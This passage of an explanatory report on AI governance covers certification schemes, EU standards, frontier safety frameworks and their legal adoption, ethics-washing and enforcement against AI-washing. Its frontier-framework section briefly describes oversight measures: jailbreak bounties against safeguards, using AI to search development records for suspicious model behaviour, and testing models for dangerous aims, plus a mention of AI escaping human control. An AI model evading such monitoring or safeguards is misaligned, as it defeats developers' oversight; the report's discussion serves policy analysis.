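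AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which makes its scheme unlike any of the older ones. A forest certifier loses nothing directly when a company it certified fells trees it shouldn't. An insurer that certifies an unreliable agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want honest tests. This incentive weakens if other insurers carry most of the risk while AIUC earns money from each certificate. Some insurers have begun to offer cover for AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. Insurance would make AIUC-1 hard to refuse only if insurers denied cover to uncertified vendors or charged them more.

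The scheme also has one company, AIUC, write the standard, approve the auditors and sell the insurance, whereas separate bodies write ISO's standards, certify companies and approve the certifiers. The quarterly tests don't make up for this, because they are meant to catch changes in the agent, not to catch dishonest auditors as the repeat readings in Gujarat were.

In 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' body, which has far more standing than AIUC and governs the SOC 2 report. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. American corporate customers routinely ask software vendors for these reports. The joint offering combines this examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests.

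The pairing could help AIUC-1 much as ISO's earlier standards helped ISO/IEC 42001, because vendors and auditors would add tests to a process they already know. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, calls the pairing promising in *Schellman CEO* but argues that better methods don't make a result credible unless the assessor is competent and independent. Desai also warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford rigorous assessments. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has an interest in stricter rules about who may carry them out, but less obviously in drawing attention to their cost.

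### How the EU gives a private text legal weight

The EU's AI Act presumes that a system built to a harmonised standard meets the law's requirements. A text written by private bodies gains this status in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, for a standard on particular requirements of the Act.
2. Their joint AI committee drafts it, and the national bodies comment and vote.
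3. The Commission checks whether the finished text accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can still show that a provider who follows it falls short.

EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete these steps. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI, such as hiring software. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

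The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission first asked for standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for comment in May 2026. Partly because these private bodies were late, the EU amended the Act in July, so the rules for hiring software and similar uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

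ISO/IEC 42001 can't take the place of these standards because the Commission hasn't cited it and because its requirements differ from the Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company considers its effects on individuals and society, but sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The Act requires companies to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and adds specific duties such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the committee wrote EN 18286 as a European text and that "quality" in its title means compliance with the law.

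Even EN 18286 covers only part of what the Act demands. A company selling hiring software can use the standard to show that its quality system is suitable. Until the other standards are ready, the company must find its own way to show that the software is accurate, that the training data are suitable and that a person can oversee the software. The Act also lets providers of most such systems assess their own conformity, so the European standard may become very hard to refuse even if no outsider checks that companies follow it.

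The committee's process for writing these texts has become contentious. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well, and to leave any remaining comments for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that the two organizations also planned to have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

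The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint about the process from someone who had questioned the transparency rules and the committee's range of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency around the standards. Consumers did have some say through the organisation ANEC, which took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning.

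### A fair trade label for AI

The Forum on Information and Democracy, which implements an intergovernmental partnership endorsed by 54 states, has proposed a label aimed at the public. *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (Zuegel, 2024) models the label on Fairtrade and would apply it to AI systems that people use directly. Assessors would require the provider to have good working conditions, a commitment to human rights and transparent governance. The product would need to serve a public interest, use data fairly and protect against discrimination, and the people it affects should have a part in its development.

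A provider would first assess itself, partly to learn, and then go to an accredited outside certifier. The proposal borrows this arrangement from the Journalism Trust Initiative, which more than 1,700 media outlets in 100 countries have joined. Fees from certified providers could fund the scheme, but this would recreate the usual conflict of interest unless funding were kept separate from certification decisions.

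Campaign groups and other civil society organisations would lead the label, and half the seats in its governing body would go to people from poorer regions. Companies and governments would have at most a symbolic role. This protects the scheme from capture but makes it harder to recruit companies. Small forest owners in Sweden left the FSC process when they felt they had too little influence, and AI companies have more power to start a rival label than those owners did. The proposal cites the risk of rival labels as a reason for including industry at all.

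Consumer demand is uncertain too. The paper acknowledges that Fairtrade remains somewhat niche and that FSC certificates cover only about 5% of the world's forests. Public purchasing looks more promising. If a city required the label for chatbots that answer residents' questions, a provider without it could lose the contract. The paper recommends this kind of support and suggests aligning the label with a UNESCO assessment that officials use when they buy AI.

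The table shows which of the seven conditions for authority each scheme meets best and worst. These are judgements based on public evidence, not scores.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Condition met best | Condition met worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Builds on an established position | Refusing costs the largest developers little |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A particular product | Its criteria have a respected professional body behind them | Few buyers have a clear reason to insist on it |
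| Responsible AI Institute | A particular system | Companies and outside experts helped to shape it | It had no existing network of auditors and buyers |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent, with tests every quarter | Security chiefs who buy agents helped to write it | One company holds several roles |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality system, often by self-assessment | The law rewards those who follow it | Critics dispute how the committee makes the rules |
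| Public-interest label | A provider and its product | Campaigners would accept its rule-making | Providers have little reason to join |

### The easiest badge or a common baseline

Critics of certification worry that buyers will settle for whichever badge is easiest to get. If a certificate really lets a client skip months of review, as Aventra Group's announcement suggests, then the client is relying on a check of the vendor's procedures instead of asking about its product. A vendor that pays for quarterly test attacks on its agent gains nothing extra from that client, so it has less reason to continue the tests.

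Industry schemes in forestry let owners avoid the FSC, and AI vendors could similarly avoid the harder tests if buyers asked only whether a supplier had "an AI certification".

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 reply that a common baseline has to come first. A company can't test its AI systems properly if it doesn't know which ones it runs or who is responsible for them, and the standard requires it to identify both. A demanding test at the outset would exclude many smaller vendors, as the FSC's requirements excluded small tropical producers, and buyers would have too few certified suppliers to insist on certification. Auditors can also add harder requirements to shared procedures later, as in the joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, which adds technical tests to a report that customers already request.

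Roberts and Ziosi propose a version of this division of labour. Traditional standards bodies would handle well-understood problems, and newer, faster organisations would work with them to write the detailed technical specifications. This suits both, since ISO is slow but widely trusted, and a specialist group can change a test within weeks.

The baseline argument is convincing about where to start but less convincing about what happens next. ISO's quality standard has been widely used for nearly four decades and still covers procedures rather than results. The industry forestry schemes did become stricter, but they faced a demanding rival and public criticism from campaigners. ISO/IEC 42001 has no competitor with comparable reach.

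Companies therefore need a reason beyond the baseline certificate to take harder tests. In Europe the AI Act provides one, because a company with a good quality system still has to show that its product meets the law's other requirements. In ordinary software sales, it depends on the buyer. A bank might treat ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a baseline and also ask for the AI agent's latest test results, or it might sign the contract on the basis of the certificate alone, which is the easiest credential to get.

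## How did companies' frontier safety frameworks come to be written into law?

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of a private AI framework becoming a legal requirement. In September 2023, only Anthropic had one. By January 2026, California required every large developer of the most advanced models to publish one and keep to it, and the EU and New York had adopted similar rules. But these laws let each company decide most of what its framework says, so a developer can still weaken its promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after the California law took effect.

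### What a framework contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the usual parts of a frontier safety framework.

A frontier safety framework starts with capability thresholds. One such threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Staff then test how close a model is to the threshold, but the results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

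For a model that reaches this threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An appointed officer oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board must approve any changes. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

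### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023 and credited the approach to ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals, now called METR, published its own proposal a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: limits on dangerous capabilities, the protections needed below those limits, tests that give early warning, a response if a model passes the limits, and accountability. The response includes being prepared to pause development until the protections are sufficient.

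METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found danger. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of the idea, called it "evaluation-gated scaling". METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and saw them partly as practice for later regulation. It also noted that a California state senator and the British technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling, so officials knew of the idea almost as early as companies did.

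METR's proposal allowed one exception to the pause. If a company thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried every other way to stop it, the company could continue. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy included the thresholds, the tests and the pause, arranged in safety levels modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It left the fourth level and above undefined because they were too far from existing systems, so its promises about the most dangerous models were the least specific.

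OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It kept a stopping rule, which barred the company from releasing a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, kept the thresholds and early-warning tests but was less definite about what the company would do when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged both companies to adopt theirs. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the two companies may have been responding to officials as much as to Anthropic.

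At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop and publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The Seoul text kept the strongest part of METR's proposal, that companies would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and no one could penalise a company that broke its promise. On the five levels of uptake, the frameworks were now widely adopted, and at least Anthropic was applying its own.

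### From promise to law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave frontier safety frameworks legal weight. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Following the code is a straightforward way to show that they comply.

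Regulation soon began to influence safety frameworks in turn. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code and less on what company policies have in common.

California wrote safety frameworks into law on its second attempt. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to implement their recommendations. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach".

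Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Besides publishing a framework, developers must release a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, began as a stricter bill, but the governor and legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law.

| Text | What it took from company frameworks | What it dropped or left to the company | Maximum fine |
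|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, and a duty not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable | The company defines what counts as acceptable risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | A published framework covering thresholds, safeguards and governance | No fixed thresholds, no duty to pause and no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
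| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | The original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Under SB 53, the state can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives the developer's promises legal force, but also a reason to promise less in the document the state will enforce. Anthropic introduced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The company still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which inspired the type of document California now requires, as voluntary.

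Laws began requiring the frameworks before outsiders had verified most of them. Illinois has since tried to require outside verification. Its 2026 law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and some changes made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

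Other changes made the policy easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted it had completed some tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security standard had to withstand, and it first used that level's safeguards the same month.

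OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced a policy that had committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible without help from governments. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral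 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but finds that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nevertheless thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much.

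METR had already allowed for the argument about competitors in 2023. But it wanted a company to invoke the exception openly in a particular emergency, whereas Anthropic removed the general promise before any emergency arose. Anthropic did keep part of METR's condition. If the risk posed by rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks.

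California's law did not prevent any of this. In December 2025 Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). The commitment to pause was not a transparency commitment, and Anthropic dropped it publicly.

### A threshold met by expectation

Later that year, Anthropic concluded that it had reached one of the policy's most serious thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if it is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

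Doubling the pace means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a developer's effective computing by 9 in an ordinary year, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

Under the policy, a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document about Anthropic's newest model dated the day before, that model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

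A forecast has the advantage of coming before the danger, whereas test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

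The statement did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy for this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour, and test more thoroughly whether its models have dangerous aims. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one part of this work, a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, as completed in October. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

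Two stronger provisions apply only under specific conditions. A risk report must have an outside review if it omits important information and covers a model that crosses this threshold. On a literal reading, a finding about future models might not trigger that rule yet. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. With several strong competitors, the condition about competitors will be hard to meet.

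The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Asilomar Principles, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The July version of Anthropic's policy was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

### How well the earlier conditions fit

The most important of the seven conditions for authority was missing until governments supplied it. Before 2025, a developer that refused to publish a framework lost little, because no large buyer demanded one. Companies also didn't have to look for an easier rival scheme, as American forest owners did, because they could write easy frameworks for themselves. A company that broke its promises risked little more than criticism.

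This case fits other conditions for gaining authority better. Joining took little extra effort for the leading developers, because they set their own thresholds and were already testing their models. Officials could draw on METR's expertise and the experience of the companies' staff, though there was no network of certifiers like ISO's.

The conditions therefore explain why the frameworks had little force while they were voluntary and gained some once governments adopted them, but not why legislators chose these frameworks over the hundreds of others available.

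### Why legislators chose this text

One explanation is that the frameworks gave legislators a ready-made procedure that a law could require, whereas most ethics charters list values. METR predicted in 2023 that regulators would value tested policies and the people who had carried them out. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, describes an earlier example from social media, where platforms set up complaint systems voluntarily before the EU and India made them compulsory.

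But the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, even though it also built on the idea of a written safety protocol and several companies had already published theirs. SB 53 kept the protocol and dropped the heavier duties. Company frameworks can explain the form of SB 53 better than they can explain why it required so little.

A second explanation is that few companies develop frontier models, which made agreement easier. Sixteen companies could sign one text in Seoul, and SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of the technology industry is exempt from them. New York City's hiring law had to cover thousands of employers. But a small group of rich companies can also organise against a law, and OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047. The small number of companies may have made a narrow law easier to pass, but it can't explain why the outcome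 changed between 2024 and 2025, because much the same companies were involved in both years.

The third explanation is that companies steered the law towards what they already did. Maginative observed that most frontier developers were already doing versions of what SB 53 would require. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would inspire policymakers, and it endorsed the bill in September 2025, citing the lessons of SB 1047 and the work of the governor's experts (Anthropic, 2025). The SB 1047 duties that SB 53 dropped were also the ones that would have changed companies' conduct most.

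This doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. Newsom's advisers might have preferred transparency rules on their merits. A careful developer could also support a modest law to bind its less careful rivals, as in the "engage and push" pathway. Anthropic has since asked for more than California requires. It has proposed that Congress override state laws only if it enacts federal rules at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation. Other developers wanted different things, so the companies did not all push for the same outcome.

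The most likely account combines the first and third explanations. Company frameworks provided the model for the law, and political resistance, some of it from companies, limited the law to roughly what the leading developers already accepted. This judgement is based on the sequence of events, because the public record of who asked for which clause is incomplete.

Researchers could test these explanations by tracing each clause of SB 53 and the RAISE Act through its drafts and comparing the changes with companies' letters, lobbying records and meetings with officials. If legislators used the companies' procedures mainly because they needed a text to work from, those procedures should appear in the earliest drafts, along with parts of METR's proposal that companies disliked. If companies steered the law, duties should disappear soon after companies objected to them, and the wording should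 move closer to the companies' existing policies. If the laws passed mainly because they covered few companies, sponsors should have won support by narrowing them to fewer developers, even when the duties stayed the same.

Illinois's audit requirement is another test of whether developers steered the legislation, because it goes beyond what they had promised. If developers opposed the requirement and lost, the steering explanation becomes weaker. If they supported it, researchers would need to know whether they had already planned such audits, and whether the audits that follow are demanding enough to burden them at all.

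## When is an AI ethics claim ethics-washing, and what deters it?

Ethics-washing means using ethics claims or ethics bodies to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without behaving accordingly. Critics apply the term to behaviour ranging from outright fraud to slow committee work, and different kinds call for different remedies. American authorities have punished companies for specific false statements about their AI, but mostly for exaggerating what it could do. A general promise to be responsible is much harder to challenge in law.

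### Where the charge came from

"Ethics-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", a term most accounts credit to the environmentalist Jay Westerveld, in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment. Reusing towels saves water, but it also saved the hotels money, and Westerveld complained that they did little else for the environment.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, applied the term "ethics-washing" to technology policy and credited it to a conference talk by Chris Marsden that May. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate were treating ethics as the easy option, so "ethics" had become a new name for industry self-regulation. On one conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, yet blamed the British government for DeepMind having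 received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

Wagner's other example was the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission didn't just call for applying the Charter's rights to digital technology. If a right appears only in an ethics guideline, people can't take a company to court for ignoring it, so restating legal rights as ethical guidance could make them look optional.

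The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote those guidelines, made a similar complaint, calling them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides from March 2019 (Metzinger, 2019). Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando were assigned to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and the final text instead describes "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh.

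Metzinger still thought the European Commission's guidelines were the best in the world. In an article that April, extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but added that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom, who had helped him draft some text that the group did not use, agreed with both judgements in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

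At least one deletion followed pressure from two academics rather than industry. The group removed a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if it stayed. The account of industry's role comes mainly from members who were unhappy with the result, and the lobbyist they most often named declined to comment.

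### Why some philosophers defend AI ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies misuse ethics but argues that their critics have overreacted. Some critics now equate ethics with company ethics boards and voluntary codes. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and attributes it to three mistakes: seeing moral philosophy as a public relations tool, seeing it as a rival to political action, and dismissing it as an ivory-tower exercise. She describes ethics as inquiry into what people should do, which can help them compare policies, including laws.

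Under New York's rules on hiring software, an auditor can calculate how often a tool selects men and women, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is unfair, and why. The charge of ethics-washing also depends on moral reasoning, since it assumes that companies ought not to mislead people.

Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) argue in *Economies of Virtue* that companies' funding of ethics teams, research and conferences leaves the field financially dependent on the businesses it is supposed to hold to account. As universities lose public funding, researchers have more reason to accept corporate money. Phan and colleagues disclose that their own book began with a A$9,000 grant from an academy that relies mainly on public money and members' subscriptions.

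Company funding doesn't make an argument wrong, and readers can judge a paper on facial recognition for themselves. Papers that nobody wrote because no company would pay for them are harder to notice. Critics therefore have good reason to examine who funds the field and which questions it neglects, but they still have to answer the field's arguments.

### Four cases that critics confuse

Definitions of ethics-washing differ over whether motive matters. Papademas and colleagues describe it as proclaiming principles without changing behaviour, while Metzinger defines it as joining an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. A company that carefully followed its own code but used it to lobby against a law would be ethics-washing only by Metzinger's definition, whereas one that sincerely adopted a code but never applied it would be ethics-washing only by the first.

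It is more useful to ask exactly what went wrong, because the relevant evidence and the remedy depend on the answer. Most accusations of ethics-washing fall into four cases.

The clearest case of ethics-washing is a false claim, such as a company saying it tested a hiring tool for racial bias when it had not. Records, former employees or an independent test can show that the claim is untrue. Existing law handles this kind of case best.

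A claim can also be true but irrelevant. A developer asked whether its model could help someone make a weapon might point to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is real, but it concerns how the company manages AI, so it doesn't answer the question. To detect this, a reader has to compare the risk they are worried about with what the assessor examined. Such a claim can mislead without anyone lying, much as the hotels' request about towels did.

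Sometimes a company makes a sincere promise and later drops it. Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Neither reversal proves that the original promise was insincere. Outsiders can check whether the company kept the promise while it was in force, whether it announced the change, and whether the change came just as the promise became expensive to keep. Even a sincere promise can mislead readers who don't realise that the company may withdraw it at any time. A company that withdraws a promise also keeps any goodwill the promise had already earned.

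Finally, companies may use ethics claims in a campaign to delay legislation. Every statement in the campaign can be true, and the companies may even behave well, so the relevant evidence is what they ask legislators for, both publicly and privately.

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- People with a stake in the technology take part early and regularly.
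- Someone independent oversees the process.
- The organisation explains how it reached its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- Ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights.
- The framework states how it relates to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

The last criterion is easy to meet and unusually revealing. DeepMind's representative praised the company's ethics without accepting responsibility for a breach of data protection law, a position that would have been difficult to defend under a framework that put legal duties first. But the criteria assess only how an organisation designs its framework, so a company could meet all six and still release a dangerous product. Outsiders also need evidence about the product and the company's conduct.

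### What a certificate tells a buyer

A buyer may learn very little from even an honest claim. A certificate is informative only if careless firms find it harder to get than careful ones do.

Suppose 200 firms apply for an AI safety certificate. Half are careful and half are careless, but a buyer can't tell which are which. The table compares two possible certificates.

| | Certificate A | Certificate B |
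|---|---|---|
| Careful firms that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Careless firms that pass | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of certified firms that are careful | 90 of 170, or 53% | 90 of 110, or 82% |
| Share of uncertified firms that are careful | 10 of 30, or 33% | 10 of 90, or 11% |

Before seeing a certificate, the buyer would put the chance that a firm is careful at 50%. Certificate A raises it to only 53%, although nine out of ten careful firms hold one. Certificate B raises it to 82%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

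P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(pass)

For certificate A, the overall chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the answer is 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.53. For certificate B, the overall chance of passing is 0.55, so the answer is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82.

How much a pass tells you about a firm depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. If certificate B became strict enough to halve both rates, so that 45 careful firms and 10 careless ones passed, a pass would still mean an 82% chance that the firm was careful. A high fee does not help either if it puts off both kinds of firm equally. Schemes that advertise how strict or expensive they are may therefore be no more informative than their rivals.

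The chance that a certified firm is careful also depends on what share of firms are careful to begin with. If only one in ten were, a pass on certificate B would raise a firm's chance of being careful from 10% to 33%. The certificate would still be useful, but most firms holding it would be careless.

For the same reason, general ethics statements carry little information. Careful and careless firms can both publish a page about fairness and accountability, so a buyer who reads one should still put the chance that the firm is careful at about 50%. A definite promise, such as never selling facial recognition to the police, is more informative because a firm that wants those sales would lose more by making it. But the promise is informative only if somebody would notice a breach and the firm would lose something as a result.

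These pass rates are invented, and a buyer would struggle to find the real ones. A certifier could publish how many applicants fail, but a high failure rate is reassuring only if most of the firms that fail are careless. A more helpful figure would be how often certified products later had serious problems, compared with similar uncertified ones. When auditors have reasons to be lenient, as in Gujarat, more careless firms pass and the certificate loses value.

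Penalties for lying can make claims more informative, even without a certificate. If fear of prosecution stops most careless firms from making a claim that careful firms can make truthfully, the claim helps buyers tell the two apart.

### What happens to companies that make false claims

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, began bringing cases over "AI-washing" in March 2024. AI-washing means exaggerating how much a company uses AI or what its AI can do. The table covers some of the best-known cases, drawing on SEC (2024), Seward & Kissel (2024), the website State of AI and *The First Real Test*, an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

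| Company | What it claimed | What authorities found or allege | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital | It traded for clients using AI | It misled clients and investors about its technology | Chief executive paid over $460,000 and accepted a five-year industry ban; a board member paid $60,000 |
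| Kubient | Its AI had caught far more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and received a year and a day in prison |
| Presto Automation | Its AI took orders at restaurants | Another company owned the technology, and people intervened far more often than investors were led to believe | No fine |
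| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders | Founder pleaded not guilty |

The case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, could become the most important. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million while the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero". They also allege that he prioritized investors' orders so the app would seem to work smoothly. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court had to decide how far the law reaches. Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first of its kind to head towards trial. The court scheduled a status conference in the criminal case for 5 November 2026.

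The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, launched a group of cases called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025. Many concerned claims made to other businesses, which is relevant because most AI certificates are aimed at business buyers. The FTC has also pursued vendors that supplied misleading marketing material for other companies to use.

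Few of these cases involved ethics, but the FTC's December 2024 complaint against IntelliVision did. The company had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias", and the FTC said that it lacked evidence for this. The resulting order forbids the company to make such claims without proper testing but imposed no fine. IntelliVision's claim was testable. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if the company had said only that it was "committed to fairness".

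Enforcement has continued under the Trump administration, although the FTC has narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not exaggerated claims about what it could do. On 30 October 2026 the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC has no special rule for AI claims and relies on the general law against fraud.

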